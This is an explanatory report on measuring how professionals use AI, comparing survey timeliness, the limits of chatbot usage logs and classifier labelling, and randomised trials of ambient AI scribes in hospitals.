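The new report was therefore about 14 points out of date. The usual margin of error for 1,300 respondents is 2.5 points, so a reader who considered only sampling error would have missed a discrepancy nearly six times as large.

Growth can't stay that steady, because everyone would be using AI by August 2026. Adoption usually slows as fewer non-users remain. One way to allow for this is to assume that the number of users per non-user keeps multiplying at the same rate. That number rose from 0.45 to 2.23 in the year, and continuing at that rate would put adoption at 80 percent on publication day, 11 points above the published figure. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that 83 percent of lawyers used AI. Steady growth would have brought adoption to 93 percent by then, and slowing growth to 86 percent. The slowing estimate therefore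 looks closer, though Bloomberg Law surveyed different people and counted any kind of AI.

The 31 percent could also be too low. LawNext (2025) cites a survey by Smokeball, another legal software company, in which AI adoption among small and solo firms rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 53 percent in 2024. If half of 8am's population was already using AI in 2024, growth over the following year was 19 points, and the report was only about 7 points behind on publication day. But the American Bar Association's 2024 survey put use at 30 percent, according to LawNext's *AffiniPay's 2025 Legal Industry Report Portrays a Profession at a Technological Crossroads* (2025), which supports 8am's figure. (AffiniPay was 8am's earlier name.)

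Nobody could have predicted the later pace of change from the first two surveys. After the rise from 27 to 31 percent, Black (2025) wrote in *The Legal Industry Report 2025* that "growth isn't exponential", but predicted larger increases within a year. At that rate, a figure would have gone out of date by a third of a percentage point a month, but the next survey implied a rate almost ten times as fast.

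### Comparing one year with the next

Organisations have been adopting AI quickly as well. In the Thomson Reuters surveys, the share of professionals whose organisation used generative AI rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025, as Tech Monitor (2025) reports, and then to 40 percent. The last rise took about nine months, not the 12 that the Thomson Reuters Institute describes, because it collected the 2025 answers in January and February and the next ones in October and November of the same year. The share therefore rose by 2 percentage points a month rather than 1.5.

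A stricter measure in the same surveys, the share who said generative AI was already central to their organisation's workflow, rose by only 3 points. In early 2025, 29 percent had expected it to become central within a year. About three months of that year remained at the time of the later survey, but most of that 29 percent were probably too optimistic. A finding about whether people use AI at all may therefore go out of date long before one about how much they depend on it.

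Some of 8am's comparisons with its earlier results don't hold up. LawNext reports that the share of AI users who saw no productivity benefit fell from 16 to 6 percent. But in the latest survey, another 33 percent chose an answer saying that AI improved their work but saved no time. That answer was apparently not available in the previous survey, where the shares who saved time and the share who saw no benefit add up to 100 percent. The share of users who saved no time rose from 16 to 39 percent.

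In its summary of the results, 8am (2026) also reports that use of AI for general research more than doubled, from 26 to 58 percent, but Black gave the earlier figure as 46 percent. 8am's press release reports that individual use of AI tools made for lawyers doubled from 21 percent, but Black gave that figure as the share of firms using them. Anyone citing a trend should look up the earlier report, which usually takes a few minutes.

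### Do opinions change more slowly?

Doctors' general feelings about AI have changed much less than their use of it. The AMA surveyed physicians in August 2023 and November 2024 (*Augmented Intelligence Research*, 2025), and again in January and February 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned was 30, 35 and then 37 percent, according to the chart in the 2026 report. That share rose 7 points in about 29 months, while the share naming at least one use of AI rose 34 points. The last increase, from 35 to 37 percent, is small enough to be chance.

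The share of physicians who were more concerned than excited fell from 29 to 25 percent between the first two surveys, according to AMA's *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*, and about 40 percent have felt equally excited and concerned throughout. The results may be stable partly because the question asks how physicians feel about the "potential increased use of AI" in their work. For most physicians, increased use meant trying AI for the first time in 2023, but in 2026 it meant using AI more than they already did. A physician could therefore have become much happier with AI and still have mixed feelings about a further increase.

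Lawyers' attitudes have changed faster. LawNext reports that between 2024 and 2025, the share of law firm respondents who were mainly hesitant about generative AI fell from 35 to 24 percent, while the share of legal organisations using it rose from 14 to 26 percent.

Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) then reported a sharp move in the other direction. Among law firm attorneys who used AI at least three times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73 to 51 percent in a year. Among those who used it up to twice a week, the share fell from 38 to 16 percent. Most of the shift was towards neutral rather than negative answers.

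Some of this decline could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because frequent users grew from 27 to 47 percent of firm attorneys. If the most enthusiastic occasional users became frequent users but were less enthusiastic than the group they joined, the positive share would fall in both groups. But if the less frequent group includes attorneys who never use AI, the positive share among all firm attorneys fell from about 47 to 32 percent, which movement between the groups can't explain. So opinions can change quickly, and an official shouldn't assume that an old attitude figure is still accurate.

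### From fieldwork to publication

Professional bodies and companies usually publish within a few months. The AMA's latest fieldwork ended on 2 February 2026 and its report came out in March. Academic journals can take far longer:

- UK GPs: Blease and colleagues finished their fieldwork on 26 January 2025 and published on 25 November, 10 months later.
- UK public sector workers: A survey of 938 people, including NHS and education staff, took place in November 2023 and reached a journal in 2025, at least 13 months later. Blease and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence on clinicians.
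- German orthopaedic and trauma surgeons: Zehnder, Aasen-Hartz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in medicine*, surveyed members of a professional society in February and March 2024 and published in September 2026, 29 months later.
- Taiwanese teachers: Liu, Qu and Zhang (2026), in *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace*, used answers from October and November 2023 and published in November 2026, 35 months later.

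*Teachers' competence, self-efficacy, and their attitudes toward generative AI in education* (Darko, Qi and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 352 Indonesian teachers but gives no fieldwork date, so readers can't tell how old the answers are.

Even the shortest of these delays left the published figure out of date. Reported use among GPs rose from 25 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent a year later. If the rise was steady, use had already reached about 47 percent when the January 2025 figure appeared in the journal.

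The Taiwanese study is less likely to be out of date than its 35-month delay suggests. Liu and colleagues found that teachers who felt more stress from generative AI also felt lonelier at work, and that the lonelier ones reported putting in less effort. The study did not aim to estimate how many teachers use AI, and the links it found might well outlast the 2023 version of ChatGPT, even if the amount of stress has changed completely. But its advice to school leaders in late 2026 still assumes that the tools cause teachers similar trouble, and nobody has checked that with the same teachers.

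Slower publication does have a benefit, which is fuller documentation. Blease and colleagues described their sampling in far more detail than the AMA did in its much faster report. Researchers could get most of the benefits of both speed and detail by posting a full preprint as soon as they have analysed the answers.

### When an old figure does no harm

Zehnder and colleagues used their 2024 survey answers to call for the medical community to pass resolutions on how authors may use AI in scientific papers. One of them sits on the digital committee of the German orthopaedic society. Their call relies on two findings from 2024: 19 percent of doctors aged 45 or under and 17 percent of older doctors had already used ChatGPT to write a paper, and 77 percent of the younger group and 86 percent of the older group thought authors should disclose such use.

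The call for rules still holds despite the delay. Use has presumably grown since 2024, which makes rules more relevant, and support for disclosure would have to fall by about 30 points to lose its majority. The paper's account of what AI can do is much more out of date. Citing a study from May 2024, it describes searching for literature as still a challenge for generative AI, but chatbots that search the web and link to real papers were common well before September 2026.

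The call for evidence that the British medicines regulator opened in December 2025 passes the same test. It cited a 2024 survey of NHS staff, by then one to two years old, but the decision to consult did not depend on exactly how many staff supported AI.

An out-of-date figure would matter more in a decision about costs. If a rule required an annual check on every GP who uses generative AI, the January 2025 figure would imply about 18,000 checks in a profession of 72,000. By November, about 34,000 would have been needed, so a regulator that budgeted from the newly published paper would have had about half the money it needed.

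### Keeping the findings current

The simplest remedy is to ask a few questions more often. The doctors' network that Blease and colleagues used already runs a monthly survey, and four rounds a year would cost about £30,000 in vouchers, plus the network's fees. Monthly rounds would add little, because two samples of a thousand can differ by 4.4 points by chance, and use among GPs was rising by only 2 or 3 points a month. Over a quarter, the rise would be large enough to detect.

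A fixed panel, which follows the same people, would measure change more precisely. If 7 percent of a thousand panel members started using AI in a quarter and nobody stopped, the margin of error on that change would be only about 1.6 points. A panel would also show whether Law360's frequent users had become less positive or whether less enthusiastic colleagues had joined them. But panels lose members, and the people who stay may be unusual. Researchers would also have to add newly qualified practitioners, and asking people about AI every three months may prompt them to try it.

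Surveys should also record which tool each respondent used. Respondents often couldn't give the exact version, because suppliers update their products without much notice and many professionals use AI inside other software. They could more easily give the product's name and say whether their account is free or paid, which together with the fieldwork date would narrow down the version. Surveys should keep an "other" box, since GPs used one to report Heidi.

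Finally, a publisher could give each finding an expiry date. A rough method is to divide the error that a decision can tolerate by the pace at which the figure has been moving. With a tolerance of 10 points, the surveys above give:

| Finding | Recent pace, points a month | Months until 10 points out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals using generative AI (8am) | 3.2 | 3 |
| Organisations using generative AI (Thomson Reuters Institute) | 2.0 | 5 |
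| Physicians naming at least one use (AMA) | 1.7 | 6 |
| Physicians more excited than concerned (AMA) | 0.24 | 41 |

By this measure, 8am's 69 percent figure expired about six weeks before its release. The method's obvious weakness is that the pace can change. It would have given the 31 percent figure two and a half years, which the next survey showed was far too long. A publisher could bring the expiry date forward whenever a major product comes out or a regulator changes the rules. Officials shouldn't discard an expired figure, since it may be the only one available. If use has only risen since the survey, the figure still works as a minimum.

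### Which findings last

Some reasons for distrusting AI have held steady even though use more than doubled between 8am's 2024 and 2025 surveys. In both years, 42 percent of respondents named ethical considerations as a major obstacle. Doubts about the reliability of AI's results barely changed either (42 percent, then 39 percent under slightly different wording). By contrast, the share who called lack of knowledge a significant challenge fell from 38 to 20 percent. This makes sense, since lawyers can learn about a tool by using it, but using it doesn't remove their duty to keep a client's secrets. Two surveys of different people are weak evidence, though, so it is also worth asking lawyers again what worries them.

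Practitioners' duties last longer than any survey finding, and officials can look them up in professional rules and case law. A survey can show whether practitioners know about a duty and what they find hard about meeting it.

People can also go on distrusting a tool because of a fault that has since been fixed. Law360 found that firm lawyers' greatest concern was AI giving wrong answers. If the tools became much more accurate, many lawyers might keep naming that concern for years, especially those who tried an early chatbot and gave up. A survey would still describe their opinion correctly, but an official who used it to judge how often current products make mistakes would be relying on lawyers' memories of older products.

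## What usage logs show and what they miss

AI companies store the conversations people have with their chatbots, and several now publish statistics about them. Unlike surveys, usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory or candour, and they can cover more recent use. But the statistics still depend on someone's judgment about which conversations to count and how to classify them, and the company usually doesn't know which of its users are doctors, lawyers or teachers.

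### How a conversation becomes a statistic

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic's researchers analyse conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes in detail. It works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from chosen products and dates. The Economic Index used to rely on seven-day samples and now takes a slice of every day's conversations.
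2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it. Some questions have set answers, such as work, personal use or coursework. Others are open, such as "what task is the user working on?"
3. Software counts the set answers. It converts each open answer into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters. Claude then writes a description of each cluster.
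4. The tool drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, or merges them with others, so that nobody can pick out an individual.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group, but never the conversations themselves.

The Economic Index links conversations to jobs by matching each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both had a language model match each conversation to one of O*NET's "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, and OpenAI reported its results in even broader groups.

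OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts up to July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the number of conversations as 1.5 million. Microsoft's study, *Working with AI* (2025), covers about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, its free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half are a random sample. The other half are conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the researchers used to judge which activities Copilot did well. They warn of strong selection bias in this half, since users decide when to click, just as people who volunteer for a survey decide whether to take part.

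Conversation logs can't show what share of people use AI, because they contain only users. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, estimates adoption from web traffic data on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the countries it covers, over half of people aged 25 to 34 used a chatbot in February 2026, compared with about 8 percent of those aged 65 and over. Traffic data have the advantage of covering several companies at once, but they don't show whether a visitor was a teacher or what the visitor wanted.

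### Which users are lawyers?

The Economic Index infers the occupation from the task. A conversation about drafting a contract counts towards the occupation that usually drafts contracts, whoever typed the request. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs this way, and its own figures show that the inference can be far off. In a 2026 survey of Claude users, 23 percent of respondents gave management as their occupation, but management accounted for only 4 percent of sessions.

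Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude mostly for things other than managing. If managers made up the same share of users as of survey respondents, and used Claude as often as everyone else, at most about one in six of their sessions (4 divided by 23) would count as management. Managers may also have been more willing to answer the survey, or may use Claude less often than programmers do. Either way, an official who took the 4 percent as the share of users who are managers would probably be badly wrong.

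Chin and Richmond (2026), of OpenAI, used a better method in *Work at the Frontier*. They analysed over 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users who had given their role or department when signing up for a business account, so they could compare each person's stated occupation with the task in the message. Most messages (61.5 percent) involved generic tasks, such as writing an e-mail. Another 21.8 percent fitted the sender's own occupation and 16.8 percent fitted a different one. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5 percent fitted a different occupation, and among people in legal roles it was 56 percent. Inferring a legal worker's occupation from a non-generic message would therefore give the wrong answer more often than not.

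This may be AI "expanding what people do at work", as OpenAI presents it, but lawyers were doing sums and writing advertisements for their firms long before ChatGPT, and Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell how people would have divided their work without AI. The sample also takes job titles from business accounts but messages from the same people's individual accounts. A careful lawyer may keep client work in the business account and use the individual one for everything else, which would make the sample understate how much legal work lawyers do with AI.

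Most people who ask AI about law may not be lawyers, so usage logs can mislead readers who assume they are. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 users are lawyers, and 40 percent of lawyers' conversations are about law, compared with 2 percent of everyone else's. If each user has 100 conversations, lawyers have 160 about law and the others have 1,992. Lawyers then account for about 7 percent of the legal conversations, and a report on "legal use of AI" would mostly describe other users, such as tenants, employees and people getting divorced.

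| Study | Whose use it covers | How it identifies the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude users | From the task in the conversation |
| *Working with AI* | US users of Bing Copilot | From the work activity in the conversation |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts | From occupation data, with results only for groups of 100 or more users |
| Chin and Richmond | Individual accounts of US users who also have ChatGPT Business | From the role or department the user gave |

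*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, reports that Chatterji and colleagues used a threshold of 100 users. The threshold protects privacy, but it also means a narrow specialty, such as paediatric surgeons in one state, would never appear.

### What the logs contain on each profession

The most direct finding on teachers comes from the ChatGPT study. David Deming, an economist who co-wrote it, told Harvard (2025) that educators' top use was documenting and recording information. This O*NET category is very broad and could cover a lesson plan, a pupil's report or the minutes of a meeting, so it is little help to a ministry that wants to know whether teachers let AI mark essays.

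Finer categories can't always separate teachers from students, because both produce similar things. A worksheet could come from a teacher preparing a lesson or a student preparing for an exam. Anthropic classes educational materials as typical of coursework, although some of the conversations that produce them are for work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) provides data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, including preparing instructional materials. The data are useful for tracking that activity from month to month, but corporate trainers and private tutors prepare instructional materials too.

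A second OpenAI study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), includes OpenAI's own employees, whose jobs the company knows. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) as in November 2025. In-house legal staff at an AI company are hardly typical, and 13 times as many tokens does not mean 13 times as much legal work. An agent that reads a folder of contracts and rewrites its own summary four times will produce a lot of text, even if the lawyer needs only one paragraph of it.

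Clinicians are hard to identify in these studies. Chin and Richmond left out messages that fitted healthcare occupations, because healthcare was not among the eight occupation groups they studied. Searching for medical topics would not find doctors either. Health is the most common subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that Americans agreed to share, and accounts for one conversation in ten, but most of the people asking are presumably patients or their relatives. Health questions make up the largest share of conversations at around 5 and 6 in the morning, and Anthropic finds that medical questions become more common at weekends, when most clinics are closed.

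A chatbot's logs don't cover many of the AI tools that clinicians and lawyers use. On Blease's questionnaire, British GPs wrote in the name of Heidi, an AI scribe, and no study of ChatGPT conversations would have found that use. Such a study would also miss a solicitor's use of the AI in a legal research database.

### Labels depend on wording too

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, use its tool to study their own questions about Claude conversations. Each group got results from roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the tool is sensitive to how researchers phrase a question. Bad phrasing can lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford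 question because it strongly suspected this had happened.

The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people in WildChat write more stories and chat more casually than Claude's users do, so some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they test a questionnaire on students and then send it to surgeons.

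A common mistake is to require an answer for every conversation. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong and offer no option for "nothing", Claude will name a fault each time, however small. Claude also tends to use alarming language. Anthropic warns that it may describe a cluster of legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A bar association could easily mistake that label for evidence of a scandal, when many of the conversations might be people asking what a clause in their lease means.

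Anthropic has measured some of the errors. About 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, in a test that covered topics but not judgements about behaviour or mood. Around 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the tool puts each in only one cluster. Running the tool twice on the same data gives different clusters, so a small difference in size between clusters may mean nothing. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends using a fixed set of answers rather than open-ended ones.

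Small error rates matter most for rare uses. Suppose that 1 percent of teachers' conversations are about marking, and that a classifier finds 90 percent of these but also puts 2 percent of all other conversations in the same category. The published share would be

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\% \approx 2.9\%$$

The classifier's estimate would be almost three times the true figure, and about two thirds of the conversations it labeled "marking" would be about something else. A larger sample would not fix this. Google's ATLAS report covers 15 million conversations (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*), but a classifier with these error rates would still almost triple the share.

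Definitions vary as much between usage studies as between surveys. According to UNU's summary of the OpenAI study, just under 30 percent of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were related to work. In the Rutgers data, which also cover ChatGPT, work is a smaller subject than health, so it can't be much more than 10 percent of conversations. Rutgers sorts conversations into 28 subjects, and a lawyer's request for help with a letter or a spreadsheet is probably counted under a subject other than work. OpenAI counted messages and Rutgers counted conversations, and the dates and people differ too, but the definition probably explains most of the gap.

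### Conversations are not people

A profession's share of conversations is a poor guide to how many of its members use AI. Suppose that among 100 teachers, 10 have 50 conversations a month each, 40 have one each and 50 have none. The log would contain 540 conversations, 500 of them from the same 10 people. It would describe those 10 teachers' habits in detail but would not show that half of the 100 use AI. A survey could provide that figure, which a ministry would need to plan a training course.

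Conversations also vary in length between tools, even when they produce the same kind of work. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its tool for longer tasks, had a single human prompt. If a law firm's staff switched from chat to Claude Code, their message count would fall by more than nine tenths even if they wrote just as many articles. Something like this has already happened inside OpenAI, where Johnston and colleagues report that Codex, the company's agent, has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Someone looking only at ChatGPT's logs might have concluded that the staff were giving up on AI.

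Usage logs also don't record what happens after the user closes the window. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), analysed 249,834 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the findings, over half involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. The person set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

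The finding about adaptation needs some care because the log shows only the changes users ask for during the conversation. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they don't know whether people used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved or whether a specialist checked it. A regulator of lawyers or doctors may care most about whether a specialist checked it.

### Who decides what to publish

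Companies choose which products to include, which questions to ask and which results to release. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing collections of conversations that users agreed to share. Its 24,521 conversations come from 5,000 users and cover 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. That breadth is valuable because a single company can't publish figures on its competitors' products. But 5,000 users is a small number to divide among professions, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025.

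Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups partly addresses Reuel's complaint. The groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. But Anthropic chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and paid to run the analyses.

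In the pilot, Anthropic removed or altered clusters containing 4.28 percent of conversations for Stanford, 3.85 percent for Oxford and 2.96 percent for METR. These shares are too small for the filtering to have changed the broad picture much. The filtering matters more for rare kinds of misuse, since a use that made up 4 percent of the Stanford conversations could in principle have been removed entirely. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, and says it shared most of the misuse it found.

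The pilot omitted much more before any filtering, because it had no data from Team or Enterprise customers, or from API customers, who can build Claude into their own software. A hospital or large law firm that takes confidentiality seriously is likely to be on one of those contracts, so the missing conversations may include the most careful professional use. The Claude Code sample was even narrower, because it included only consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

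Researchers at Imperial College London audited the privacy of the pilot's data but not its accuracy. They had two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed. The same strict privacy makes accuracy hard to audit, because an outsider can't check Claude's labels against conversations that nobody may read. A company could get around this by asking a few thousand volunteers to let auditors read their conversations and check the labels.

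Rutgers collects its data without going through the company. Its 73,852 panel members gave researchers their ChatGPT conversations for a year, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. But these people volunteered, and those most willing to share their conversations may be the ones who rarely put anything sensitive in them. A doctor who discusses patients with ChatGPT would have good reason not to join.

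### Audit logs in hospitals

The main problem with chatbot logs is having to guess who the users are. Audit logs from electronic health records avoid this because clinicians log in under their own names. These logs also cover everyone who uses the system, including people who ignore surveys. Their weakness is how they measure the time people spend.

The software needs a rule for when a pause counts as a stop before it can convert time-stamped actions into minutes of work. Suppose a doctor types for two minutes, examines a patient for four without touching the keyboard, and types for one more. A rule that stops the clock after one idle minute counts four minutes, while a rule that waits for five idle minutes counts seven. Neither total includes a phone call to a pharmacist before the doctor opened the chart.

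The way a log counts idle time could especially distort a study of AI scribes. A doctor who writes a note mostly types, while a doctor who checks an AI draft mostly reads. If the log counts some of that reading as idle time, it will overstate the time saved. If the doctor leaves the draft open while talking to the next patient, the log may understate it. The fall in active documentation time at UCSF was too large for a modest error of this kind to reverse, but such an error could easily change the number of minutes.

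An observer with a stopwatch could measure the log's error in a given clinic, but would have to do so both before and after the clinic adopts the scribe, since a log that measured typing time accurately might not do the same for reading time. Even an accurate count of minutes would not measure mental effort.

### Choosing between a log and a survey

Logs are much better than surveys at showing when people do things. Anthropic found that on 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Rutgers found that questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fall by half over the winter break. A questionnaire that asks what people usually do could not detect these patterns. If an education ministry banned AI from coursework on a Monday, an AI company's logs could show by Friday whether requests for essays had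 dropped on its own product.

Usage logs also show the mix of tasks better than surveys do, particularly the small tasks that people forget to mention. Comparisons over months need more caution, because new users change the mix. Anthropic reports that its early users were highly technical and that the most recent ones use Claude for lower-paid work. The share of conversations about programming could therefore fall even if programmers used Claude exactly as before, because people in other jobs, such as receptionists, had started using it.

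A decent survey is still a better source than usage logs for what share of a profession uses any AI at all, why people avoid it, whether their employer allows it and what worries them about it. Neither source can show whether a diagnosis was right or a pupil learned anything.

Time saved is hard to measure from usage logs. METR is trying to estimate it from the Claude Code logs by having Claude judge how long each task would have taken without AI, then comparing that with how long it took. Anthropic reports that Claude's estimates correlated with developers' known completion times from an earlier study, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the estimates are right on average. The method replaces the worker's guess about how long the work would take without AI with a model's guess. Measuring that time requires someone to do the work without AI.

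## What trials and outcome records show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI. The groups should then differ at the start only by luck, so if those with AI finish their notes sooner, AI is the likely reason. Trials of AI in medicine, law and teaching are still few, and most have been small and short. But they test claims about AI's effects, where surveys are weakest.

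### Two AI scribes at UCLA

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, divided 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) into three groups. For two months from November 2024, one group could use Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, another could use a rival, Nabla, and the third carried on as usual. The main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note, as recorded in the electronic health record (EHR) log.

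In the preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 percent compared with the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). Those using DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, but the interval runs from a 9.4 percent fall to a 5.9 percent rise, so DAX may have saved no time. The evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX is weak, because the interval for the difference between them only just excludes zero (0.1 to 15.5 percent).

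UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note with Nabla fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. In the control group, which had no scribe, it fell by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4, perhaps because those physicians knew researchers were timing them or because December visits were simpler. A hospital that gave everyone Nabla and compared times before and after would have credited it with saving 41 seconds a note, but the trial supports a saving of about 23. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, that comes to just under eight minutes.

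One reason for the small saving is that physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds each. Using Nabla in every visit might save less time per note, because physicians probably chose the visits where they expected it to help.

### When a questionnaire is good evidence of an effect

The UCLA physicians also answered questionnaires about burnout and workload. Relative to the control group, work exhaustion scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4. DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, although the log showed no clear time saving for them. This fits the UCSF study of perceived and logged time, which suggested that scribes relieve mental load even where they save few minutes.

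Researchers have little choice but to measure burnout by questionnaire, and in a randomised trial that can be sound evidence. If every physician overstates exhaustion by half a point, for example, the difference between the groups stays the same. Physicians also report only how exhausted they are, not how much the scribe helped, and researchers work out its effect by comparing the groups.

Randomisation does not remove the effect of knowing which group you are in. There is no placebo for an AI scribe, so physicians who got the tool they wanted may have answered more positively, and those who did not may have answered more negatively out of annoyance. Lukac and colleagues describe the improvements as potential and want larger trials to confirm them.

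Another trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system (UW Health), found a similar benefit. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone gets the tool, but at randomly assigned times. Sixty-six physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received a scribe made by Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that UW Health could not practically have given everyone the scribe at once anyway.

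With the scribe, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). That interval just excludes zero, but the researchers don't count the rise as significant. They had two main outcomes, so they had halved the usual threshold for each to avoid finding something by luck. (Consultant360 places the trial in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Both this trial and UCLA's appeared in *NEJM AI*, a separate journal from the same publisher.)

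Participants in the Wisconsin trial completed 99.7 percent of the surveys. By contrast, *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a before-and-after survey without a control group at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 percent in 42 days, but only 30 percent of the scribe's users answered the follow-up survey. If burnout did not change among the other 70 percent, the fall across all users was about 6 points instead of 21.

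The Boston survey may still have been roughly right, so dismissing it because of its response rate would have been too harsh. In the Wisconsin trial, where almost nobody dropped out of the surveys, the share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 percent, a drop of about 21 points, as in Boston. Both studies used the same questionnaire and equivalent cut-offs, but the close match is partly luck because the Wisconsin trial had only 66 participants.

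### How many minutes do scribes save?

The Wisconsin practitioners spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes with the scribe. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports 30 minutes less documentation, but that figure seems to be for a different measure, work outside normal hours. When Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3 percent of observations, which they suspected were artefacts of converting the log to a standard working day, the reduction in work outside normal hours shrank from 30 minutes to 11 and was no longer significant. The reduction in time spent on notes hardly changed when they removed outliers.

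The largest study of scribes was not randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the people without the tool from the change among the people with it. Adopters' documentation time went from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight hours of scheduled patient visits, while the others' went from 2.55 to 2.66. The unadjusted calculation is

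$$(2.57 - 2.68) - (2.66 - 2.55) = -0.22 \text{ hours} \approx -13 \text{ minutes}$$

Half of that difference comes from an increase in time among clinicians without scribes. At UCLA the control group's time had fallen, so omitting the control group can bias a result in either direction. The unadjusted figure is also a little rough, because the "after" period began when the first clinician at each site got a scribe and so included months before later adopters had theirs. Adjusted for that timing and other factors, the saving was 16.0 minutes (13.7 to 18.3), or about 10 percent.

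A press release from Mass General Brigham calls these savings "daily", but many academic doctors see patients on only a day or two a week. Adopters averaged about 27 visits a week. If each visit were scheduled for half an hour, they would have 13.5 scheduled hours and save about 27 minutes a week. Counting 16 minutes for each of five working days would give 80 minutes.

The earlier study at UCSF, which had no control group, found a fall of 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour, or 39 minutes per eight hours. That is more than twice the five-system estimate, although UCSF was one of the five. Some of the gap reflects heavier use, since the UCSF physicians used the scribe in most of their visits. Clinicians in the *JAMA* study who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes. Even that figure may overstate the scribe's effect, because clinicians volunteered for it at four of the five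 sites, and those who found it useful presumably used it more.

Surveys and logs differ most on after-hours work. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* (2025) describes a survey of 272 clinicians at six health systems who reported 0.9 hours less after-hours documentation once they had a scribe. The logs in the *JAMA* study showed a fall of 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which could be due to chance, and the confidence interval ruled out savings of more than about 7 minutes. Even if the 0.9 hours was a weekly saving for doctors with 40 scheduled hours, it would come to 11 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which is still above that limit. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* mentions claims that scribes save physicians about an hour a day, far more than any of these logs show.

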